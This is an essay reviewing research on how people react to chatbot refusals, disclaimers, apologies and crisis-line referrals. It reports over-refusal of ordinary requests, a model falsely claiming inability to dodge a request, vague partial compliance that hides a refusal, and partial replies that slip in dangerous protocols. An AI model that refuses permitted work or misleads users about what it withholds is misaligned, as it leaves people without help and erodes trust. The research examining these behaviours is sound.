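Partial compliance may be scarce because of how companies train their models. During training, a program called a reward model scores a chatbot's replies, and the chatbot learns to produce the kind that score well. Zheng and colleagues tested five reward models and also used GPT-4o as a judge. These six scorers often ranked partial compliance as the worst kind of refusal. When the user's motive was malicious, several gave direct refusals the top score.

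Zheng and colleagues think the reward models undervalue what users like. But the low scores for vague replies may also be reasonable, because a vague reply is a poor answer to an innocent request and an unclear refusal of a malicious one. The models' scores were not always sensible, however, since two models ranked full compliance first on requests that looked harmful, whatever the user's motive.

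### Choosing between two chatbots

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used data from people who asked their own questions instead of playing a part. On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, sees replies from two language models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pasch analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each limited to a single request.

Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest. The classifier was 88% accurate on a test set. It distinguished ethical refusals from technical ones, such as a chatbot stating that it can't see today's gold price, and both from disclaimers, where the chatbot states a reservation and then tries to answer. The table shows how often each type of reply won. The remaining comparisons were losses or ties.

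| Reply | Won overall | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | n/a |
| Ethical disclaimer, then an answer | 38% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer, then an answer | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Ethical refusals won half as often as technical ones. This fits the idea that people mind a refusal more when it implies they have done something wrong. But the two kinds of refusal answered different requests, which may also explain the gap. People may understand why a chatbot can't supply today's gold price, but they know it could write a rude joke.

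The disclaimers are better evidence of how people respond to stock phrases. One example begins with "As an AI language model" and a statement that the chatbot doesn't encourage gambling, then gives the betting formulas the user wanted. Replies of this type beat a normal answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for ethical refusals. Visitors seem to have tolerated a sentence of boilerplate if an answer followed it. Pasch didn't compare the same reply with and without the boilerplate, but the size of the gap suggests that the refusals lost mainly because they gave no answer.

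Pasch also tested whether refusals did better when they were longer or closer in meaning to the user's request. Ethical refusals won only 8 in 100 comparisons, but an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 9 more wins per 100. The same increase in length was associated with about 8 more wins per 100 across all types of reply, so visitors may have preferred longer text in general.

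The study's closest measure of tailoring is a refusal's similarity to the request. A refusal that mentions phone numbers and privacy would score higher than "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." A one-standard-deviation increase in similarity was associated with 1.6 more wins per 100 for ethical refusals and 2.5 more for technical ones. Pasch recommends avoiding formulaic refusals, and these results are consistent with that advice, but the benefit is small. The wording also wasn't randomly assigned, so something else about the more similar refusals could explain it.

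Visitors were a little more accepting of ethical refusals when a request was clearly unacceptable. These refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's moderation software flagged the request as harmful, and 7% when it didn't. Of the requests that received ethical refusals, 70% were unflagged. Many of these were ambiguous or trivial, such as requests for light-hearted jokes or help cheating in a video game. People who ask for such things probably have good reason to find a moral explanation irritating.

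Chatbot Arena probably exaggerates how much people mind refusals in everyday use. Its visitors are self-selected and come to compare models, and a refusal looks worse next to a full answer than on its own. But people can also switch chatbots in everyday life. *User preferences for large language model refusals* models the market for chatbots and finds that strict refusals by proprietary models help lower-quality open-source models compete for users with risky requests. A company whose chatbot refuses too readily may therefore send some people to a worse source of advice.

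### Stock apologies

None of these studies varied the "I'm sorry" that opened many older refusals. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella et al., 2025) varied chatbot apologies, but for mistakes rather than refusals. Its 162 participants read conversations between a chatbot and a user called Alice. In one, Alice said only that she liked problem-solving and teamwork, and the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching. In another, it invented an academic reference, and in the third, it got the time of a booking wrong.

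Participants then chose between two apologies at a time. A rote apology was only "I'm sorry." An explanatory one added the cause of the mistake, such as a failure to account for the time zone. An empathic one began "I'm so sorry" and described how the mistake might have affected Alice. The same correction followed all three, so participants could not prefer one apology because it came with more help, a control the refusal experiments lack.

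Overall, participants liked explanatory apologies best and rote apologies least. The order depended on the mistake:

- For the wrong booking time, participants preferred explanations to empathy, and empathy to the rote apology.
- For the career advice, they preferred empathy. The explanatory apology did not do significantly better than the rote one, and some people took its mention of biased training data as an excuse.
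- For the invented reference, none of the differences was statistically significant.

So giving a reason can backfire when it seems to shift the blame. A refusal that cites company rules might also backfire, because although it doesn't blame the user, it can sound like an employee using the rules to avoid responsibility.

People rarely objected to the rote apology for being scripted. When participants rejected it, fewer than 2% called it boilerplate or generic, and about 3% called it insincere. When they chose it, 61% praised it for being short and direct. People who enjoyed chatting casually with chatbots tended to prefer the empathetic apology, while those who didn't were more likely to choose the rote one, so a single style is unlikely to please everyone.

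The study measured which apology people preferred for Alice, not which one made them trust the chatbot more. It asked participants whether they would trust a chatbot to be right next time, but only for each kind of mistake. Some of the same researchers question whether a chatbot can apologise at all. *Chatbot apologies*, by Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, argues that chatbots produce apologies by echoing what humans say, and may not be the kind of agent that can take responsibility. If users share this view, leaving the apology out of a refusal does little harm.

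### The case against partial compliance

On ratings alone, companies should use partial compliance whenever they don't want to answer in full. The style is also familiar, because people often decline requests vaguely to avoid embarrassing each other. It doesn't accuse anyone of bad intentions, and it gives a malicious user no explicit refusal to argue with.

Partial compliance is safe only if the chatbot leaves out the right details. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested language models on biological research requests, including "dual-use" ones, where the same knowledge could serve medicine or weapons. Nine models refused fewer than half of the dual-use requests and partly helped with at least 10% of them. Some partial replies steered the user towards harmless information, but others amounted to a full synthesis protocol with a disclaimer. Replies of the second kind don't meet Zheng and colleagues'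 definition of partial compliance, which rules out actionable detail, but they show that a company can't judge safety by counting replies labelled "partial compliance".

The more basic objection is that partial compliance, as Zheng and colleagues define it, misleads people. Someone who is getting threatening calls and receives the vague reply about phone records may conclude that the chatbot has told them all it can and that nothing more can be done. After a blunt refusal, they would at least have known to ask elsewhere, and a redirection could have pointed them to their phone company.

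The vague answer can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, because people draw conclusions from what a helpful speaker omits. In discussing privacy policies, *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) argues that someone who gives partial information implies that there is nothing else relevant to tell. Doctors and librarians also leave things out, but a doctor who omits a minor side effect usually does so because the patient doesn't need to know it, while the chatbot omits exactly what the user asked for.

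Anthropic opposes this kind of reply. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its chatbot to behave, allows Claude to decline part of a task without giving its reasons, but Claude must be open about declining, like a "transparent conscientious objector". Anthropic also wants Claude to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look for help elsewhere. Part of its argument is that Claude talks to so many people that a small dishonesty that seems justified in one conversation could damage trust in many later ones. This is the company's reasoning and not a finding, but the experiments on refusals can't contradict it because they covered only single exchanges.

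Partial compliance lowered ratings of transparency, among other measures, by less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Participants therefore considered a reply that concealed a refusal more open than one that stated it. Perhaps they were judging how forthcoming the reply sounded, since they couldn't see what the chatbot had left out. This means transparency ratings can't be used to detect successful concealment. Researchers would need to ask people whether they thought they had received a complete answer, and then check whether they were right.

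Like partial compliance, a false claim of inability can make a refusal more pleasant but less honest. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* describes an older model, Claude 3 Sonnet, that could draw simple pictures with text characters. When a researcher asked whether it could draw a cat this way, it said yes, but it denied having the ability when asked about a bomb. Because Chatbot Arena visitors judged technical refusals less harshly than ethical ones, a company that trained its chatbot purely on user ratings could reward false claims of inability.

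An honest alternative would give the same general information and add a sentence saying what it leaves out. For the phone-number request, the chatbot could explain that phone companies keep records, say that it has left out ways to identify a private person, and suggest reporting nuisance calls to the phone company. The added sentence could be the same every time without making the rest of the reply generic.

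Zheng and colleagues didn't test this version. Their redirections openly refused and were rated lower than partial compliance, but they also offered information on a related topic instead of the one the user had asked about. The lower ratings could reflect the open refusal, the change of topic, or both. Pasch's data on disclaimers are encouraging, because chatbots that openly stated a reservation still did far better than chatbots that refused. But many of those chatbots then answered in full, so the data don't show how people would react to an openly incomplete answer.

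## Repeated refusals and trust in a chatbot's other answers

The experiments on single refusals show that people dislike being refused, but not whether this affects how they respond to the chatbot's later answers. Suppose the person who asked about the phone number returns a week later to ask about taking two painkillers together, and the chatbot correctly advises against it. If the earlier refusal makes them less likely to follow this advice, it has done much more harm than annoying them once.

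One large experiment provides evidence against the simplest version of this worry, which is that each stock refusal slightly reduces trust, so people believe a chatbot less the more often it refuses. The experiment doesn't rule out other versions.

### An experiment with two, four or no refusals

Nahar and colleagues varied how often a chatbot refused and whether it gave a reason. Their 599 participants in the United States each read 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, along with the chatbot's replies. Some answers were correct and others were deliberately false. In every refusal, the chatbot said it was "unable to answer that question". When it gave a reason, it said it had found either conflicting information or too little relevant information.

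The study had five groups of about 120 people each. One group saw no refusals, two saw two, and two saw four. In each pair, only one group was given reasons for the refusals. In every group, half of the remaining answers were correct and half were false.

Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings for refusals.

| | Two refusals in 18 replies | Four refusals in 18 replies |
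|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Reason given | 1.91 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason made refusals noticeably less unsatisfying when they were rare. When refusals were frequent, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Repetition of the reasons may also have contributed to this difference, because the chatbot had only two to give. People who saw two refusals read each reason once, while people who saw four read each reason twice. Reading the reasons a second time may have made them sound like excuses. The experiment can't show whether four different reasons would have worked better.

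At the end, participants rated the chatbot overall on 13 items, including whether it was trustworthy, reliable, likable and useful, and whether they intended to use it again. These ratings did not differ significantly across the five groups. Participants also rated the chatbot's other answers as equally accurate whether it had refused four times, twice or never.

Participants didn't consider the refusing chatbot's answers more accurate or more confident either, though one might expect people to put more faith in a source that admits when it doesn't know something. In an earlier study, *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) similarly found that people considered a system that made no suggestion in uncertain cases as competent and trustworthy as one that always made a suggestion.

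People with a strong need for definite answers were the exception. Nahar and colleagues measured this need with statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." Participants who scored one standard deviation above average rated the chatbot that never refused 0.41 points higher overall than the ones that did. They were no more dissatisfied than other people with individual refusals, so the refusals seem to have affected their view of the chatbot rather than their reaction to each reply. They were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones, so if a company reduced refusals to please them, they would receive more guesses and have more trouble than other users spotting the wrong ones.

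### Why people preferred a wrong answer

Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. On the five-point satisfaction scale, answers of either kind scored nearly two points higher than refusals, while correct answers scored only about three-quarters of a point higher than false ones.

Satisfaction therefore partly measures whether people got an answer. Nahar and colleagues point out that when companies train models on people's preferences, a chatbot could learn that guessing earns a better rating than admitting it doesn't know. They conclude that user dissatisfaction alone isn't enough reason to make a chatbot refuse less.

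People who gave refusals close to the lowest possible score later rated the chatbot about as highly as people who had never been refused. A company that looked only at ratings of individual replies might conclude that its refusals were destroying trust, when most users had just disliked a few replies.

### What the result leaves open

The chatbot's overall rating didn't fall with each increase in refusals, from none to two and then to four, as it should have if each refusal removed some trust. But with groups of this size, the experiment could easily have missed a drop of about 0.2 points. The researchers also averaged the 13 ratings into one score because they rose and fell together so closely, so a small loss of trust could be hidden by people's opinions of how friendly or useful the chatbot was.

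The 18 replies appeared in random order, which Nahar and colleagues say prevented them from testing whether a refusal affected how people rated the answers after it. The group averages provide some indirect evidence. With two refusals placed at random, about two-thirds of the other answers come after at least one refusal, and with four, about four-fifths do. If refusals had greatly lowered people's belief in everything that followed, the average accuracy ratings should have fallen too. A brief effect on only the next answer could still have gone unnoticed.

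Other features of the experiment make it a poor guide to safety refusals:

- The chatbot refused because it supposedly lacked knowledge. "I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" suggests nothing about the person asking, whereas a refusal on safety grounds can imply that they are up to something.
- Participants hadn't chosen the questions. Someone who needs an answer about their own medicine loses more from a refusal than someone rating a list of replies for money.
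- Half of the chatbot's answers were false in every group. Errors on that scale may have shaped people's opinions so strongly that a few refusals made little difference, although the average overall rating of 3.28 out of 5 left plenty of room to fall.
- The session typically took less than 17 minutes, and nobody received safety advice afterwards that they could follow or ignore.

### Financial advice after two blanks

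The closest test of what people do after a refusal comes from personal finance. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight decisions, such as which credit card to choose. For each one, participants picked an option, read a message from an AI adviser, and could then change their minds. One group got advice every time, while the other got the message "No advice available." on two of the middle decisions. On the last two decisions, the AI gave everyone sound advice to switch, and the researchers counted how often people switched.

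| | Switched after getting advice every time | Switched after two decisions without advice |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The 30% of participants who rated their expertise highest followed later advice more often if the AI had sometimes given none. They seem to have tired of constant advice, even though it was always sound. When their first choice was wrong, those who got advice every time followed the advice 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Those who sometimes got a blank message instead showed no such decline. Clinicians who get too many alerts react similarly.

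Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to mental effort, because the experts who saw blank messages reported less of it. But they estimate that lower effort accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the gap in acceptance, which is about 15 points, so most of the gap is still unexplained.

The result for everyone else is more relevant to safety advice, since most people who ask a chatbot about a rash or a suspicious email don't think of themselves as experts. Acceptance in this group fell by about five points, but the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 13 points to a rise of about 3, so the experiment doesn't show whether withheld advice harms them.

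The researchers had also told participants beforehand that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help. They had refined these instructions with 360 other people, and they excluded from the analysis anyone who misunderstood the instructions. Ordinary chatbots don't prepare people for refusals in this way. Wolczynski and colleagues expect unexplained silence to do worse, because people may see it as a failure or as arbitrary.

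People can also draw the wrong conclusion about a case when a system gives no answer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with an AI system that withheld some of its predictions. The clinicians undertreated compared with their performance without AI. The study attributes this to how they responded to the missing predictions, not to the system withholding the wrong ones. Perhaps some took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A person whose chatbot declines to discuss a symptom could make the same mistake, which is a reason for the chatbot to add that the symptom may still need attention.

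### The same disclaimer on every answer

A disclaimer accompanies advice and warns people to be careful with it. It could lower trust in good advice as well as bad, and people might stop reading it if an organisation attaches the same one to everything.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a fixed disclaimer as part of an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from a law school entrance exam and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then saw a chatbot's advice, which was often wrong, and could revise their answers. In one group, every piece of advice ended with the same reminder to verify the information because the chatbot might lack context.

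On the logic questions, people who saw the disclaimer were better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice than people who didn't. When they estimated the number of beans in a jar, they moved less towards the chatbot's estimate but got no better at telling a good estimate from a bad one. A scripted sentence can therefore improve people's use of advice, at least when they can check it, and an argument is easier to check than a count of beans that are partly hidden. But each person saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it over longer use.

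In a trial with medical students, a fixed warning made no detectable difference. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, had 186 students diagnose three ambiguous cases and then read an opinion, supposedly from ChatGPT, that disagreed with them. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time if they saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", and 15.3% of the time if they didn't. The estimate is imprecise, so the warning could have halved or doubled the odds of a change. Both groups also changed their diagnoses so rarely that a warning had little room to lower the rate.

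In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people about 15 medical conversations with a chatbot, some of which included disclaimers. Trust depended mostly on the accuracy of the advice, and was about two points lower on a seven-point scale when the advice was inaccurate. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. Everyone read the conversations in the same order, so an early disclaimer or piece of bad advice may have affected later ratings, and the study could not detect this. Denecke and Gabarron also judged the accuracy of the advice themselves, without a clinician.

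Each of these three studies lasted a single session. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) followed 45 frequent chatbot users for two weeks. Participants installed a browser tool in which a separate language model checked each reply and flagged problems such as flattery or possibly invented facts. Nearly all of them became more aware of the risks, but this didn't necessarily change how they used chatbots. One participant said they now believed chatbots got things wrong more often than they had assumed.

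That remark describes how flags on particular replies led to a lower opinion of chatbots in general. This was an improvement if the person had previously trusted chatbots too much. But the flags came from an outside tool and each explained a specific problem in a reply, so they don't show how a chatbot's own stock disclaimer would affect trust over two weeks.

### The missing test and a clue to its result

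None of these experiments, and apparently no other published one, gives people several scripted safety refusals or disclaimers and later correct safety advice from the same chatbot. There also seems to be no published experiment in which a chatbot tells people to see a doctor about a series of trivial complaints and then about a serious one. Such over-cautious advice would resemble a false alarm more than a refusal, and false weather warnings make people less willing to follow the next warning.

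Research on how chatbots phrase advice hints at which refusals would damage trust most. Su compared a chatbot that gave a plain numbered list of steps with one that also acknowledged the person's worry and asked about it. The warmer reply raised people's sense of being cared for by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. People rated the plain reply as slightly more competent, but that difference could be due to chance. Still, how competent the chatbot seemed predicted whether people meant to follow the advice better than how cared for they felt.

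*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied how warm a chatbot's replies were and how closely they fitted the user's context. Again, only trust in the chatbot's competence predicted whether people relied on it. In that experiment, relying on the chatbot meant departing from the experts' view, so a chatbot that seems competent can mislead people as well as help them.

If competence matters most, a refusal that makes a chatbot seem incapable should reduce trust in its later advice more than one that makes it seem cold. "I'm unable to answer that question" sounds like the chatbot is admitting it isn't capable, yet in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, four such refusals did not lower the perceived accuracy of its other answers. A safety refusal is more likely to make people doubt the chatbot's goodwill, which may matter less when they decide whether to follow urgent advice. However, both studies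 of phrasing measured trust and reliance around a single conversation, and neither included a refusal. They also can't account for people who feel accused and stop using the chatbot, and so never receive its later advice.

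## Crisis-line referrals and refusals in conversations about distress

When someone tells a chatbot or an online forum that they want to die, the scripted part of the reply is usually a referral to a crisis line. Researchers can test the referral by asking people a few hours later whether they contacted anyone, but few have done so. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts*, a review of easily accessible help, covers 24 studies, only three of which examined messages sent to people whose online posts or answers suggested they were at risk.

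### A list of helplines, with and without answers to people's doubts

The best evidence comes from Koko, an anonymous service where people describe a stressful situation and other users help them see it differently. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) used Koko to test what happens after a platform shows someone a helpline. Software flagged posts suggesting a person was in serious danger, and human moderators checked the uncertain cases. Everyone whose post was flagged saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem.

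Koko had randomly assigned users to two groups when they joined. One group saw the list and then carried on using the service. The other was also asked, "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?" Only 21.8% answered "very likely". The rest saw a menu of common reasons for not getting in touch, and could tap any of them to read a short reply. For example, someone who feared that a call would bring the police to their door could read that this happens in less than 1% of cases. The researchers had based the menu on reasons Koko users gave for ignoring earlier referrals, and the replies acknowledged that each worry had some merit.

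Five hours or more after showing the list, Koko asked people whether they had tried any of the services.

| | List only | List, question and replies to doubts |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged as possibly in crisis | 805 | 775 |
| People who answered the follow-up | 327 | 325 |
| Said they had used a service, out of those who answered | 39.8% | 48.9% |
| Said they had used a service, out of everyone flagged | 16.1% | 20.5% |

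The addition increased the number of people who used crisis services by about nine per 100 people who answered. The last row counts everyone who didn't answer as not having used a service, so the increase there is about four per 100 people flagged.

All of the added text was written in advance, and each person's own answer determined which passage they saw, as in the computer-tailored letters for smokers. Both groups got the same list of services, so the required content didn't change. An organisation could add something similar to its own referral without letting a person or a machine improvise.

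It is less clear which part of the addition helped. Only one group was asked how likely they were to use the services, and that question may have prompted some people to contact one even if they ignored the replies. People who read more of the replies were no more likely to report using a service, although the trial was too small to rule out a difference.

The results also depend on people's own reports. Koko was anonymous, so nobody could check them against a helpline's records. People may say they called when they didn't, because they think they should have, and this was probably more likely in the group that Koko had pressed about calling. Puzzlingly, about 41% of those who had told Koko they weren't in crisis, and who answered the follow-up, said they had used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect that some of these people had been hiding a real crisis, but some may have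 exaggerated what they did afterwards. For about two-fifths of all the people who reported using a service, the data don't record which one.

The trial didn't measure trust. The closest measure was a question about whether Koko's bot had done a good job of helping. About three-quarters of people said it had, with no significant difference between the groups. So the extra questions seem to have changed what people did, or at least what they reported doing, without changing how they rated the bot's help. One of the researchers, Robert Morris, co-founded Koko and so had an interest in the result.

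Other projects have also gone beyond showing a hotline number. In *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (2023), Cohen, Dobias, Morris and colleagues ran a randomised test of a single-session intervention built into social media. Many platforms automatically show a hotline to people who search or post about suicide, but the team noted that little research had examined whether young people use it. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (2024), Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues developed a tool that uses if-then rules to address people's reasons for not contacting services such as 988.

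### Why people don't call

The reasons people gave on Koko have little to do with how the referral was worded. Among those who doubted that they would use the services:

- 53% just wanted to chat;
- 43% didn't want anyone to call the police;
- 31% felt that their thoughts were too intense;
- 20% didn't trust professionals;
- 14% didn't have a phone.

Most of these are doubts about the helpline, not Koko, so call counts would be a poor measure of trust in whoever passed on the number. Better wording could correct a mistaken belief about the police, but it couldn't help people who don't have a phone.

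People who turn to a chatbot in a crisis may be avoiding conversation with another person, which is what a helpline offers. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had used an AI chatbot during a mental health crisis, and interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates. A third of the 53 did so because they feared that people would judge them, and a quarter because they didn't want to burden anyone.

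None of the 53 respondents reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had kept recommending one. One respondent was frustrated that "it mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep instead of calling. The advice was correct, but repeating it didn't address whatever was putting this person off calling.

We can't conclude much from the fact that nobody called a crisis line. Only four respondents described active suicidal thoughts. Far more had fallen out with someone close to them, felt overwhelmed, or had a condition that was getting worse, and a crisis line may not have been the obvious place for them to go. The researchers also didn't ask for transcripts, so they couldn't count how many people had been given a crisis-line number.

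Many respondents got other kinds of help. After talking to the chatbot, 22% used a coping technique it had suggested, 20% sought professional care, and 18% talked to a friend or relative. One described the chatbot as a bridge that kept them going until they could ring their therapist in the morning. *Mental health crises and help seeking among US adults in 2024* reports a similar pattern. Of people who sought help in a crisis, 17.5% contacted 988, while 53.2% went to a health care provider and 39.8% to family or friends. An evaluation that counted only calls to a crisis line would record most of these people as having got no help.

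### Stock phrases inside a sympathetic reply

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, a different study with the same sample sizes, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked specifically about refusals. They surveyed 53 people, of whom 32 used chatbots for mental health support and 21 were mental health professionals, then interviewed six users and ten professionals. They counted a reply as a refusal if it declined outright or steered the conversation elsewhere.

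One user turned to chatbots partly because a disability left her with little energy for seeing people. She learned to recognise "boilerplate language" inside paragraphs that otherwise seemed to continue the conversation. She thought newcomers might find this gentler than an outright refusal, but that over time it "pollutes the voice of the thing that's supposed to support you". She came to prefer outright refusals because she could at least tell that something she wrote had triggered them.

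She felt ashamed the first time she met an outright refusal, but she still preferred to know what was going on. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, participants gave their best ratings to refusals that didn't admit to being refusals. Those participants saw each kind of refusal once. Someone who has talked to a chatbot for months has had time to learn its habits, and may start to wonder which of its kind sentences are also stock phrases. If so, hiding a script inside a warm reply could damage trust in the warm part as well. This is only one person's experience, but an experiment could test whether trust falls when people see the same disguised refusal several times.

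Another user mentioned that one drink now made him tired, although he could manage a couple when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He felt "infantilized", since he obviously knew that doctors existed. He also began to wonder what the company would do with what he had told it, "because they don't seem to be on your side anymore". His doubt about the company's goodwill is a loss of trust, not just annoyance. He hadn't needed the referral, so a more tactful version might have annoyed him less but would still have been irrelevant.

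A third user was asking about the ritual use of a prayer when the chatbot told her, "I can't break curses for you." She found such replies insulting. After refusals from ChatGPT, she switched to Gemini, Google's chatbot. Surveys of a chatbot's current users would miss people who, like her, had left.

One man who had thought of ChatGPT as a friend was angry when it refused to keep discussing something, and felt he was losing a friend. He later decided that it "did the right thing by telling me to seek assistance", and wished he had listened earlier. A rating collected straight after the refusal would have missed this change. But he lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, and said he was lucky. The user with a disability found her referrals less useful. She worried that calling 988 could bring the police, and suggestions to take a walk outside didn't fit what she was able to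 do.

The survey results also weakly suggest that people react worst to refusals at first. Participants read examples of refusals and rated their psychological effect from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average ratings were 3.49 for the short term and 4.07 for the long term, both close to neutral. Professionals rated the refusals slightly higher than users did, at 4.07 against 3.64. Most participants were guessing at the effect on someone else, since only 13 of the 32 users had received a refusal when seeking support.

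Users wanted refusals that didn't imply they had done something wrong. One praised Replika, a companion app, for saying, "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." That is kinder than an accusation, but it is untrue if the app has been programmed to avoid the topic. Another suggestion was that the chatbot explain that it is an AI and can make mistakes that might hurt the person. This explanation is true and gives a reason that concerns the user rather than the company, and an organisation could use the same wording every time.

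### What these accounts can show about trust

Interviews are good evidence that a reaction exists and of how people explain it. Without them, a company might not have guessed that anyone would prefer a blunter refusal. But six users are too few to show how common a reaction is, and these six volunteered to talk about the subject, which people who shrug off a refusal have less reason to do. Tang and colleagues also took their examples from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences, a limitation they acknowledge.

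The other sample may be biased in the opposite direction. Ajmani and colleagues recruited participants through a mental health charity. All had used AI in a crisis, and 79% were satisfied with the conversation they described. We therefore can't tell from comparing the two studies whether chatbots are doing well or badly overall.

Neither study compared different wordings. The man who felt infantilised blamed a stock sentence, and he may be right, but a carefully personalised suggestion to see a doctor about one drink might have irritated him just as much. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the advice, a study would have to compare people who got different versions of the message.

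People's behaviour is an unreliable measure of trust, even over a longer period. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 people who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, through interviews, diaries and focus groups over six months. Many recognised that the chatbot flattered them, or worried about their privacy, but kept using it because they couldn't afford therapy or their friends weren't available. The researchers conclude that continued use isn't evidence of trust. A company therefore can't assume that users who return after refusals still believe what its chatbot tells them, or that those who leave have stopped trusting it, since they may just have left to get an answer elsewhere.

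### Why clinicians would refer people anyway

The professionals whom Tang and colleagues interviewed generally supported referring people to human care, but they knew that referrals can hurt. One said a bare crisis number could make a person feel that "the AI is hanging up on them". Another thought someone already hopeless might conclude that even the AI didn't want to help.

The professionals' main argument for referrals was that the alternatives are risky. One clinician thought it best to defer to human professionals, in keeping with the principle of doing no harm, because nobody knows how a person in crisis will interpret a chatbot's reply. A referral may feel like abandonment, but any other reply could be misread too. Another professional added that someone in the same room can observe a person's mood in a way that a chatbot can't.

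Users' dislike of referrals doesn't refute this argument, because a disliked referral may still prevent a death. Some evidence also supports the clinicians' fear of what a sympathetic chatbot might say. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) had a language model play people in a suicidal crisis in 960 conversations with companion apps and general-purpose chatbots. The companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, often responded without judgment, but they gave crisis referrals less often than the general-purpose chatbots (5.4% against 82.9%) and produced more harmful replies. Another language model did the scoring, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but the gap is very large.

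The argument is weaker when used to justify replies that contain *only* a referral. A chatbot can give a crisis-line number and continue the conversation, and the clinicians themselves wanted it to acknowledge the person's feelings before refusing. The argument also assumes that the person can get other help, but several of the users had turned to a chatbot because other help was too expensive, too far away or too frightening.

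One clinician's experience suggests that even a well-worded referral can damage trust. When she has to report that a client is suicidal, the client often feels betrayed and may say they will never tell her anything again. She knows these clients and isn't reading from a script, so involving someone else must be part of the cause. She can repair the relationship in later sessions, but she doubted that a chatbot could.

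One of the modest changes the clinicians suggested is for chatbots to ask people whether they would be more likely to use 988 or Crisis Text Line, a service people contact by text message. Giving them a choice should reduce reactance, and the chatbot doesn't have to improvise anything about the services. The Koko trial offers some support for including a text service. In the group that got the extra help, 18.5% of those who answered the follow-up said they had used the text line, and 5.2% said they had used a suicide hotline.

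### When the person says no

Many people will turn down a referral in real conversations. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested what happens next with 17 chatbots from eight companies. They ran 2,550 scripted conversations in September 2026. The simulated user began by disclosing suicidal thoughts, ranging from a wish to be dead to an intention to act. Each time the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined with a line such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." After ten refusals, or as soon as the chatbot stopped recommending help, the user changed the subject to medieval history.

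The chatbots made a crisis-line referral in every conversation, and 99.7% of the time it came in the first reply. They differed widely in how long they kept making it after refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped it after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash was usually still making it after ten. Eight of the 17 chatbots dropped it after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. The researchers tested an older and a newer version of five of the chatbots, and the newer version persisted less in every case.

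Persisting isn't obviously better. A chatbot that recommends a helpline ten times in a row does what frustrated the respondent who went to sleep. But giving up at the first refusal seems too quick, because a first answer often isn't final. On Koko, 43% of the people who had doubted they would use a crisis service later said they had used one.

Some models stopped repeating the referral but kept asking about the user's safety. When a user told Claude Opus 5 that they might want to kill themselves, it gave crisis numbers. When the user declined, it replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere," and asked whether they were safe. After the user declined, the four Claude models rarely recommended outside help again, but they asked about safety in nearly every reply. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept giving referrals but asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies once the conversation had moved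 on to medieval history. GPT-5.6 Luna also kept giving referrals, and it asked in 90.7%. A safety test that checked only for a helpline number would miss these differences.

Nepal and colleagues worried more about what replaced the referral. Chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner more often presented themselves as the person's source of support. Suicide-prevention courses for the public instead teach people to connect the person to other help. A chatbot's promise to stay may be comforting, and may be what the person asked for, but it could also make a helpline seem less necessary.

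Of 8,818 chatbot replies that urged people to seek help, only 173 (2%) asked about their reasons for not doing so. The Koko trial added this step, and the people offered it were more likely to report using a crisis service. A chatbot could ask the question in fixed words and draw on checked answers about police visits, cost and privacy. If the person still said no, it could help them think of someone they could be with the next day, as some of the experts interviewed by Ajmani and colleagues proposed.

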